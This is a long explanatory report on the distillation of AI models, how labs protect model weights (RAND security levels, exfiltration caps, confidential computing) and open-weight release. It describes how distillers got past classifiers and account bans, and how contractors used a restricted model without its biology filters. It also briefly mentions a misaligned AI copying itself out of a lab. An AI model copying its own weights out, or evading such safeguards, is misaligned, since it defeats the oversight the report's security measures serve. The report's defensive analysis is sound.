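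Someone who holds the teacher's weights can train the student to match the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose that after "The capital of Poland is" the teacher gives "Warsaw" a probability of 90% and "still" 4%. A written answer shows only the word the teacher picked, while the full list shows how likely each alternative was. An open-weight teacher can therefore provide more information per token than a closed one.

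Distillation saves the most compute when good answers are hard to find but easy to learn from. Suppose a student model solves a certain kind of mathematics problem once in 1,000 attempts, using 10,000 tokens per attempt. On its own, it would need about 10 million tokens to find one correct solution. A teacher model that succeeds half the time would need about 20,000, because its developer has already trained it in this skill.

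Training a student model on another model's answers takes little money and compute by the standards of frontier training. For example, 29 million answers of 2,000 tokens each total 58 billion tokens. They would cost $2.9 million at $50 per million output tokens, the price of Claude Fable in Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Training a student model with Kimi K2's 32.6 billion active parameters on them would take 6 × 32.6 billion × 58 billion = 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, less than half a percent of the compute in K2's main training run.

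The student model must already be capable, and its developer still has to pay for the main training run. Distillation replaces only part of the later training and some of the research needed to make that training work.

### Why the copy usually trails

A student model learns only from the behaviour that the prompts bring out in its teacher. Obscure facts are especially hard to copy, because a rare fact might appear in the teacher's answers once or never, and the experiments with invented biographies showed that models need many repetitions to store facts efficiently. Ways of reasoning should transfer better because they recur in many answers.

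Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own experiments, distilling a frontier model can produce a student model that helps with dangerous biological or cyber work, even when the answers it was trained on contain little about those subjects. The report gives no figures, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the finding.

Imitation alone also doesn't train a student to surpass its teacher. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, mistakes included, and a smaller student may not be able to match them everywhere. Developers can partly overcome this limit by combining several teachers, letting the student improve further by trial and error, or discarding answers that fail a test, such as code that doesn't run. A student can then surpass its teacher on some tasks.

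Timing is harder to overcome, because outsiders can't query a model until the lab makes it available, and by then the lab is usually working on the next one. Hardware also matters, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in The Next Web's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026) that China can't train models more powerful than American ones without American chips.

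The copy also lacks the original's safeguards. A student model learns to refuse requests only if its training data contains refusals, and whoever is copying the model has little reason to keep them.

### An ordinary technique

Frontier labs often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, as CNN notes, but most leading providers of closed models forbid customers to distil them. American companies also learn from Chinese models. Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves U.S. Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that Meta drew attention to its use of distillation when it released the weights of its Muse Glimmer model in August 2026. A few weeks earlier, Meta had joined Nvidia and others in a public letter defending the technique.

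Anthropic also calls distillation legitimate in itself, but uses "illicit distillation" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns to replicate a model's capabilities without permission. Such a campaign may involve fraud or breach of contract, but those are separate from training on another model's answers. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global that neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation, and that American companies had therefore chosen lobbying over lawsuits.

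### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains*, 2026). In June, Anthropic told American senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used about 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). According to Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026), that campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June.

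By September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese labs and had much larger numbers for Alibaba. It published totals for five of them, and the daily averages below are calculated from those totals.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
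| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The June allegation against Alibaba implies about 640,000 exchanges a day, so the later average is two and a half times as high. Either the campaign grew or Anthropic found traffic that it had previously missed. The companies also used some exchanges for research work rather than distillation in the strict sense. Alibaba used Claude to help with research on model architecture, and Zhipu used it to grade other models' outputs.

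The American government made its own accusation in September, in the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also called distillation the core of the firms' strategy.

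That last claim goes further than the published evidence. The agencies infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the number of requests doesn't show how much a student model gained from them. At 2,000 tokens each, Moonshot's 23 million exchanges would come to 46 billion tokens, about 0.3% of the text used to train Kimi K2. But a small amount of well-chosen data can matter a great deal late in training, so the small share doesn't refute the claim.

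Some details of the warning also need careful reading. The agencies date R1 to early 2025, but their list of models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Both came out in August 2025, so they could have contributed only to later updates. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published openly. The agencies also allege that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and K3 in mid-July, so Fable 5's answers could have influenced only the last weeks of K3's training.

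DeepSeek's widely cited training cost of $5.6 million was never the full cost of building the model, since DeepSeek itself said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The agencies call the figure misleading because, they say, it leaves out the cost of distilled data.

### The replies

The Chinese government has responded more fully than the companies. In July the commerce ministry rejected the charge that Moonshot had distilled American models to build K3, and said distillation is widespread in both countries. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* describes this as the first direct government response to the accusation. KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* reports that after the September warning, the ministry called the claims groundless, accused the United States of seeking an AI monopoly and threatened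 countermeasures.

None of the six firms immediately answered requests for comment on the warning, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have 'Systematically' Siphoned AI Models*. Alibaba hadn't replied to the Chinese newspaper Global Times in June either. In that paper, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". (Anthropic later accused SenseTime too.)

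Distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the charge of using fraudulent accounts. China's foreign ministry credited the country's progress to self-reliance, and The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* points out that the ministry's response addressed none of the allegations against particular companies. The accusers have published totals and descriptions but not the records that would let outsiders check who was behind the accounts.

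### Countermeasures and their effect

The agencies recommend that American labs detect suspicious accounts, share what they find with each other and with cloud providers, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altered answers make the stolen data less useful, but a customer whom the lab wrongly suspects would also get them, perhaps without noticing.

Anthropic uses classifiers to recognise extraction attempts, blocks the requests and bans the accounts. It tries to trace groups of accounts to the organisation behind them so it can act against them all together, and it can require users to verify their identity. Claude also now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, because the full text is better training material, but this means honest users can't read the full text either.

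These measures only partly work. When one lab tested more than 12,000 extraction requests, Anthropic's defences rejected the vast majority, but the lab built a larger campaign on the few that succeeded. After Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly resumed from other accounts. The clearest success was against Zhipu, which tried to distil Fable's cyber abilities and gave up after the safeguards degraded the results. It then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, which its staff judged to be less well protected.

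Anthropic hasn't published a measure of how much its defences reduce the quality of the copies. Amodei concedes that a lab can often identify the accounts only after much of the distillation is done, according to The Next Web. Uren expects government disruption to have limited effect because distillers use a large and profitable grey market that also serves students, programmers and hobbyists.

### Know-how that fits into a conversation

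Algorithmic insights are even harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), uses the term for methods that are not already public and that improve the main training run, later training or the running of a finished model.

Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months. At that rate, a lab whose methods are a year out of date needs almost three times as much compute for the same result, and one two years behind needs eight times as much.

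Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate how stealing a method differs from stealing weights with the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen this method before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards, provided they had the chips, data and engineers. A thief without these could still have sold the idea to someone who had them.

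The size of an insight has little to do with its value. Participants in RAND's workshop pointed out that the attention mechanism behind today's language models is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Some insights, such as the idea of a model that reasons at length before answering, also become visible to outsiders once a product is on sale.

A lab can't lock away know-how as it can weights, because researchers need to know the ideas to work on them. A training recipe may exist as code on several laptops, in a planning document, in chat messages and in the memories of everyone who developed it, so securing the code doesn't stop the recipe from leaking through conversations.

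In the study, 20 experts in AI and security rated how feasible various attacks were. They judged human spying and exploiting weaknesses in staffing and procedures to be highly feasible for attackers at every skill level. These ratings are informed opinions rather than counts of actual leaks, which a lab may never discover.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation as the main defence, with each person learning only what their job requires. They set out five levels of protection. The first two are largely good practice that many labs may already follow, and the third adds formal data classification and programmes to detect insider threats. The top two could require isolated buildings, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Such rules would slow research, and they would intrude on daily work more than the equivalent rules for weights.

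### What securing the weights still achieves

Distillation reduces the commercial value of keeping a model's weights secret when anyone can query the model. A rival that already has a good model can train it to copy many of the original's most profitable skills for a few million dollars, and labs have not found a reliable way to stop this. Secrecy still protects the abilities the copy fails to capture, and it delays rivals by the months it takes to make the copy.

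Distillation is a much poorer substitute for stealing weights when the developer restricts access to the model. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or its predecessor Mythos Preview, neither of which is available to the general public. Zhipu's failure with Fable shows that filters can also protect particular abilities of a public model. Stealing Fable's weights would have bypassed those filters. Distillation therefore barely weakens the case for guarding the weights of unreleased and restricted models.

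Criminals and small groups generally can't distil a frontier model themselves, because they have no strong student to train. But they benefit if a company that can distil one publishes the student's weights. If the agencies are right about Kimi K3, anyone can already download a model that learned partly from Fable. This weakens the argument that guarding the original model's weights keeps its abilities from criminals and small groups, at least for abilities that the filters let through.

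Leaked insights mainly help rivals that can afford large training runs. A government with enough chips to run a frontier model but not to train one would gain more from the weights. Weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make them, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat securing weights as the foundation for securing insights. They say a lab might reasonably protect its weights more strictly than its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. Weights are also easier to protect, since a lab can keep them on a few servers but has to sell the model's answers and let its researchers talk.

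## How weights are protected, and how well

How well a lab has to guard its weights depends on who might try to steal them. RAND's 2024 report on securing weights sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on what a developer would need to withstand each class.

### Five classes of attacker

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Size of one operation |
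|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
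| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

Insiders have far less money and expertise than a criminal syndicate but much better access. The two share a security level because defending against either takes a similar investment. SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how badly a government wants the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint definitions under which the leading states can run more than 100 standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones.

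RAND also lists 38 attack methods in nine categories: running unauthorised code, misusing existing passwords and keys, undermining the access control system, bypassing it altogether, attacks specific to AI, reaching isolated networks, physical intrusion, compromising suppliers, and recruiting or planting people. Strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, excellent software security is little use if a visitor can plug in a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. The experts RAND consulted judged eight of the methods out of reach for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for states, so a company that plans only for criminals may never consider them.

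Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. SL1 relies on ordinary commercial products and practices, such as two-factor login. At SL2, the company keeps its weights off laptops, encrypts them and logs every use. From SL3 up, even authorised staff can work with the weights only in ways that make copying hard. At SL4, the company moves the weights to physically separate systems and builds the most important limits into hardware. At SL5, it keeps all weights on a completely isolated network, except those it needs to serve customers.

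The number of independent layers of defence, each meant to hold if all the others fail, rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The security team also grows, from at least two dozen people at SL3 to about 100 at SL4. In 2024 RAND considered it impossible to protect an internet-connected model against the most capable states, and suggested that developing the missing measures might take five years.

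The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses about what would work.

### What the main defences stop

A criminal group trying to steal a lab's weights might begin with a fake login page that tricks an engineer into entering a password. A hardware security key, a small device the engineer must use to log in, defeats this trick. The key works only with the real site's address, so the fake page gets nothing the group can reuse. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists these keys among ten notable controls on its weights. They don't help if the group already controls the engineer's laptop, because it can wait for the engineer to log in. Anthropic therefore makes privileged users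 log in again every hour and accepts sensitive operations only from approved networks.

To control the laptop, the group usually has to run its own software on it. Anthropic allows only approved programs on employees' devices, which can block malware however it arrives. But approved software can contain hidden malicious code. RAND cites a widely used Linux utility whose maintainer had unknowingly included a backdoor, which developers found in 2024.

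If the group takes over one engineer's account anyway, it still can't open the weights, because a second employee has to approve the request. Two-person approval also stops a single dishonest employee, but it fails if two employees work together or if approvers stop paying attention. Anthropic has seen a similar lapse in attention among employees who review commands from its coding assistant. They almost never find anything malicious, so they become less careful. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours before anyone can change the code that controls access to the weights, so an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight.

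The group could avoid all these controls by finding a spare copy on a less secure machine. Thiergart (2025) mentioned in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, that researchers at AI labs sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. SL3 restricts the weights to a few central locations, and RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to make a full copy. Other people use interfaces that return only results. These need careful design, because a user can extract all the weights by repeatedly calling a function that reads out one at a time.

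The group might instead take over a server that runs the model. Ordinary encryption wouldn't prevent the theft, because the server has to decrypt the weights to use them. Confidential computing moves the decryption into a protected part of the chip. The chip generates the key and never releases it, runs only approved code, and outputs only the model's answers. An attacker or dishonest administrator who controls the rest of the server finds only encrypted data.

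RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw confidential computing as the next step, but in mid-2024 the technology wasn't ready for routine use on AI chips. Gaps remained in March 2026, when *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) described what the highest security level would require. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation still depended on the server's main processor, and manufacturers did not promise protection against physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several approved operations to extract data that no single operation would release.

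### Capping outgoing data

If every other defence fails, a cap on outgoing data can still slow a theft, because weights files are so large. For a model the size of Kimi K3, which takes up 1.4 TB at 4 bits per parameter, the time needed to send it is

time in seconds = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes × 8 ÷ connection speed in bits per second

At 1 gigabit per second this comes to 11,200 seconds, or about 3 hours. At 100 megabits per second it is about 31 hours.

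RAND recommends calculating the file's size at 4 bits per weight, even if the lab stores more, because a 4-bit copy still works well. It also recommends a large safety margin, since part of a mixture-of-experts model might be dangerous on its own. One option is to treat the file as a tenth of its real size, which here would be 140 GB.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time for 1.4 TB | Time for 140 GB |
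|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 3 hours | 19 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 31 hours | 3 hours |
| 5% of the file per year (about 18 kilobits per second) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 400 KB per hour | 400 years | 40 years |

The last two rows use limits that RAND offers as examples. The 5% limit is for all connections out of an SL4 system, and the 400 KB limit is for an SL3 server on which researchers run their own code. Someone must notice a 31-hour transfer in time to stop it, but a limit that stretches the theft to decades works even if nobody notices. Anthropic claims only that its own limits make copying the weights slower and easier to detect.

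A lab can't set the cap below the amount of data the model legitimately has to send. Suppose a popular service produces a million tokens per second, at about 4 bytes each. An attacker who could replace those answers with pieces of the weights would have all 1.4 TB in about four days. Monitoring software would probably notice so much gibberish, but the cap alone would not prevent the theft. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing legitimate traffic by processing results before they leave, for example by removing the model's written reasoning.

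Caps also work poorly for small models. At 18 kilobits per second, someone could copy out the 4-bit version of an 8-billion-parameter model in three weeks. Several people can also combine their allowances. RAND suggests that up to 50 approved researchers might each receive 1 GB of output per month. One researcher would need more than a century to take 1.4 TB, but all 50 together could do it in 28 months.

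A network cap also does not stop someone from walking out with a hard drive, or an authorised employee from copying the weights to the wrong place, and it does not protect algorithmic insights.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether caps are extremely useful and easy to live with, or ineffective and very disruptive. Both views could be right, depending on the system. A strict cap causes little disruption on a research server that returns a few numbers, but it is hardly possible on a service with millions of customers.

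### Buildings and chips that take years

A lab that suddenly decides it needs SL5 can't reach it in a few months, because some of the measures have to be part of its buildings and chips. Thiergart and colleagues belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project whose contributors include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head. They want labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. They mainly have in mind a lab whose models can nearly do AI research by themselves.

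Their first draft covers only measures that need years of preparation and adapts existing American government standards where it can. Staff would work on protected models in sealed, windowless areas like those where intelligence agencies handle secrets. Shielding in the walls would block radio signals from the equipment, which can reveal the data inside. People would enter through pairs of interlocking doors, at least two authorised people would always be present, and nobody could bring in a wireless device. Builders need to include most of this from the start.

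*TIME*'s 2025 article *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a study that found leading AI data centres vulnerable to both theft and sabotage. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the study, warned in the article that companies could end up with dozens of sites that they can't upgrade to the necessary level of security.

The draft also calls for AI chips that can shut out the rest of the server, encrypt the data they exchange and resist tampering. Manufacturers need years to develop such features, so labs have to ask for them while a chip is still being designed.

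Inside the sealed areas, the weights would stay in "weight enclaves", small isolated networks that each occupy a single site. An enclave would run only tested and digitally signed code, and hardware would limit how much data could leave. Staff would have to carry anything larger out on encrypted drives. Labs that train one model across several data centres might therefore have to stop or find a very different method, and Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question. They are also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. The draft treats a misaligned AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but leaves specific defences to later versions.

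Labs could build some highly secure systems sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design that uses proven technology to run finished models, including hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. Because the software is fixed and connections are limited, the design suits national security work and emergency response better than a general chatbot service.

### What security costs in research speed

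Researchers learn about a model partly by examining and changing its weights, and strict security makes this harder. Popular tools for debugging and interpretability often need full access to the weights, which breaks RAND's SL3 rules. Under the draft SL5 standard, researchers couldn't write and run code interactively inside an enclave, and would have to submit each program for testing and signing, even to try out a small idea. Thiergart and colleagues propose letting researchers and AI models run many experiments outside the enclaves, where they can work faster but can't access the protected weights.

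Some of RAND's experts thought a lab could not secure its weights without cutting access to a few dozen people at most. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Better interfaces would ease the conflict between security and research, since a researcher who can get the needed results through a restricted tool doesn't need to read the weights directly.

Thiergart argued in 2025 that AI companies couldn't simply copy government methods. American security clearances take too long, many of the companies' technical staff are not American citizens, and few engineers would move to a remote data centre. Thiergart also thought that dividing information as strictly as secret American programmes do would slow research too much.

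These costs are expert judgements rather than measurements, so it isn't clear whether SL4 would slow a lab by 5% or 50%. Any slowdown adds to the competitive pressure against investing in security. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security team cites an "incentive problem" as one reason the task is so hard.

### Where the labs stand

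Anthropic describes its protection in terms of its own AI Safety Levels. It introduced the third of these, ASL-3, in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report states that ASL-3 should protect weights against most attackers who don't work for a state, including criminals, activists and corporate spies. Three groups are explicitly out of scope:

- state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with newly discovered software flaws
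- about ten non-state groups with comparable resources
- "sophisticated insiders", meaning those who have access to systems that process weights, or can request it

The similar names are misleading, because ASL-3 requires less than SL3. Under RAND's definition, SL3 security must withstand insiders, such as a senior member of the research team. Anthropic's ASL-3 excludes the insiders who are best placed to take the weights.

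*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic repeated these exclusions in its August 2026 risk report. In that report, Anthropic conceded that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, and added that no other frontier developer met that standard either. A security commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), also notes that offline monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all activity on sensitive computer clusters.

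On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. According to Faisal, the ratings came from two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that neither fully met SL3 and that their security was well below what was needed against China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the labs could do much more and that governments should require them to.

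Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a good reason to doubt the exact rating, because outsiders can't see many SL3 measures, such as limits on who can copy the weights. But the main criticism still stands. Anthropic's own risk reports exclude state attackers and well-placed insiders, so a rating just below SL3 is plausible and SL4 is not. The public evidence on OpenAI is more limited and comes mainly from the anonymous sources and Rosen's statement.

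The newspaper's ratings don't cover Google DeepMind or Meta. Google DeepMind refers to RAND's levels when it sets security targets for models with certain dangerous abilities, but these targets don't show what security it has achieved. Meta needs to protect only the weights it hasn't published.

In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were far behind. If that guess and the newspaper's ratings are both about right, the two leading labs made only modest progress over the next 18 months, while their models became much more attractive to thieves.

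### Are cloud staff insiders?

Anthropic also offers Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the weights are on computers that those companies manage. Some of their employees may be able to access the machines. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider by their access to systems that process weights, and doesn't specify whether the person has to work for Anthropic.

Suppose an engineer at Google, which develops competing models, copies Claude's weights from a Google server. If the engineer counts as an outsider, this is corporate espionage, which ASL-3 is supposed to prevent, but ASL-3 doesn't cover theft by sophisticated insiders. Critics object that treating Google's engineers as insiders excludes hundreds of people with both motive and opportunity, some of whom have interests that conflict with Anthropic's. Few readers of Anthropic's policy would expect "insider"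 to include Google's engineers.

One reply is that a cloud engineer with permission to maintain a server would still be breaking in if they copied what is on it without leaving a record, because their permission doesn't cover that. This seems right, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic's defences would stop that engineer.

RAND doesn't rule out cloud storage at SL3, provided that the developer uses a network reserved for sensitive data and shares no machines with other customers. But it rules out access to the weights by any third-party service, and it doubts that a standard cloud service could meet SL4. The risk depends mainly on who can reach the weights in unencrypted form. A technician who can read a running server's memory could take the whole model, while one who can move only encrypted files poses little danger. Confidential computing could largely settle the dispute by keeping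 cloud administrators out of that memory. Until then, Anthropic could clarify its claim by stating which of its partners' employees ASL-3 is meant to stop.

### What people have taken so far

| Incident | What got out | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | The weights | Nothing comparable remained secret |
| Mistral model, 2024 | A quantised copy of the weights | The full-precision weights |
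| Google trade-secrets case, charges in 2024 | Over 500 documents, including chip designs | Model weights |
| Anthropic's contractors, 2026 | Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview and other models | Weights and customer data |
| Recording device at OpenAI, 2026 | Possibly conversations | Weights, as far as OpenAI can tell |
| Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic, 2026 | Internal messages, salary records, some customer details | Weights, source code and users' conversations |

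In the two cases in which weights leaked, the companies had already let them leave their own systems, and nobody had to break into a lab. The weakest point was the recipients' security. Meta had offered LLaMA's weights to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone posted the files for anyone to download. Mistral's chief executive blamed its leak on an employee of a customer that had early access. The Mistral leak also supports RAND's advice to base calculations on 4-bit weights, since a compressed copy was useful enough for people to download and run.

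The Google case shows what an employee can take without touching any weights. Thiergart cites it as a warning because many people regard Google as an industry leader in security. Strict caps on outgoing data would have made little difference, because documents are tiny compared with a weights file.

In April 2026, Anthropic discovered after an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. Its own monitoring had not detected this. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that access remained possible for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it included the restricted model Mythos Preview, without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors lost the model once the key stopped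 working, whereas a thief with the weights would have kept it. But for those two weeks, they had much of what the weights would have given them.

In October 2026, police arrested an OpenAI engineer whom they suspected of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. The engineer pleaded not guilty. Such a device could record discussions of plans and algorithmic insights, but it could not copy the terabytes of numbers that make up a model's weights. The same month, the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but accused Cathedral of overstating the danger. The agents did not reach the servers that hold the weights, which is the protection that keeping those servers separate from business systems should provide. The intrusion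 doesn't show how well the servers would withstand a direct attack.

There is no publicly confirmed case of anyone breaking into a frontier lab and stealing the weights of a closed model. That is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and a government that had stolen a model would have good reason to use it secretly. According to RAND, most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of major state attacks they knew about had never become public.

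## What open-weight release means and why labs do it

In the second half of 2026, Moonshot AI, Meta and Amazon each published the weights of a very large model. Anthropic and OpenAI work hard to keep theirs on their own servers. Publishing weights is one of several ways to share a model, and the companies that do it usually earn their money from something else.

### Degrees of access

| Access | Example | What users can newly do |
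|---|---|---|
| Invitation-only service | Claude Mythos Preview | Chosen organisations can use the model |
| Public service | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anyone who accepts the terms can use it and build products on it |
| Weights under a restrictive licence | Amazon's Ergo | Run it privately, examine and change the weights, keep a copy for good |
| Weights under an open-source licence | DeepSeek-R1 | Use it for any purpose and sell access to it without a special contract |
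| Weights, training data and code | OLMo, Apertus | Check what the model learned from, and retrain it from scratch with changes |

In April 2026, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to organisations it trusted to defend computer systems. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anyone can use a model offered as a public service, but the company can still withdraw access, and in practice a government can too. In June 2026, the Trump administration effectively forced Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*).

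Downloaded weights keep working whatever happens to the developer's service. Users can also host the model without sending data to the developer, a benefit The Decoder lists alongside customisation and lower costs. Researchers gain the most from having the weights. They were able to make GPT-2 name Rome as Canada's capital only because they could edit its weight matrices.

Running a large model still takes powerful hardware. Ergo's smallest official version is 626 GB and needs at least four or eight of Nvidia's data-centre chips, depending on the type. Meta advertises Muse Spark Open as a model for the desktop, using two Apple Mac Studios with a terabyte of memory between them. The model uses 42 billion of its weights for each token, which at 8 bits per weight means reading 42 GB. One Mac Studio's memory is fast enough to do that about 29 times a second, which is enough for one person but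 not for a business with many customers.

The last step, publishing the data and code too, matters mainly to people who study models. For example, Cooper and colleagues relied on OLMo 2 32B's public training data to test the model for memorisation. With an ordinary open-weight model, researchers often have to guess what the training data contained. Some releases fall in between. Nvidia, for instance, has released much but not all of the training data for its Nemotron models (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*).

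### Open weights and open source

Companies often call open-weight models "open source", a term from software. Source code is the text that programmers write and edit, and a program is open source if anyone may use, change and share that text. Nobody writes a model's weights by hand, and reading them reveals little about how the developer produced them. In that respect, releasing only the weights resembles releasing a program without its source code, but the comparison isn't exact because people can modify a model by fine-tuning the weights alone.

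The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit organisation that approves open-source software licences, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. Under it, everyone must be free to study, modify and share the system, and to use it for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers don't have to release the data itself, partly because they can't legally share some kinds, such as medical records.

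Others define openness differently. Lambert reserves "open source" for models that come with their training data and code. RedMonk (2026), an analyst firm, calls a model "fully open" if it has an OSI-approved licence, whatever its developer has disclosed about the data. DeepSeek-R1 is fully open by RedMonk's definition but not open source by Lambert's. Even popular models with generous licences generally don't meet the OSI's standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the OSI requires.

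Ergo's licence shows how a usage limit can disqualify a model regardless of its data. According to *Amazon Ergo* (Cornelißen, 2026), people may use Ergo commercially, fine-tune it, and share or sell copies, as long as they include the licence. But a company that offers Ergo to others through a programming interface needs a separate contract with Amazon once its corporate group's total revenue reaches $20 million in twelve months. A furniture retailer with sales of $50 million would need a contract to sell such access even if it earned only $1,000 that way, while a much larger retailer could run its own customer-support chat on Ergo without one.

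A company that must negotiate a contract is not free to use the model without asking permission. The licence also limits how people may modify the model, by forbidding them to deliberately bypass its safeguards, and how they may study it, by forbidding them to use it to reconstruct its training data. The OSI's definition makes no exception for such restrictions, even if they are sensible. Ergo is therefore open-weight but not open source, and publishing all its training data wouldn't change that.

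Meta's Llama 2 had the same problem in 2023. Its licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, and the OSI objected when Meta called the model open source. A licence is also hard to enforce on files that anyone can copy. According to Cornelißen, versions with the safeguards removed were circulating on Hugging Face by the day after Ergo's release.

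### Why companies give weights away

Suppose a closed lab charges $10 for a job that costs it $2 in computing. If a comparable open model appears and hosting companies offer the same job for $3, the closed lab has to cut its price or lose customers. A company that never sold such jobs loses nothing, and if it uses AI in its other products, its costs may fall. Economists call this commoditising a complement, which means making one product cheap to raise the value of another that people use with it.

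SemiAnalysis calls the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 the first open model that approached the frontier. Meta earned its money from advertising, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained in 2024 that releasing Llama didn't undercut Meta's income the way releasing a model would undercut a closed lab's. He also didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed platform, as its apps depend on Apple's. Outside developers built tools around Llama and found ways to run it more cheaply, which Meta could then adopt.

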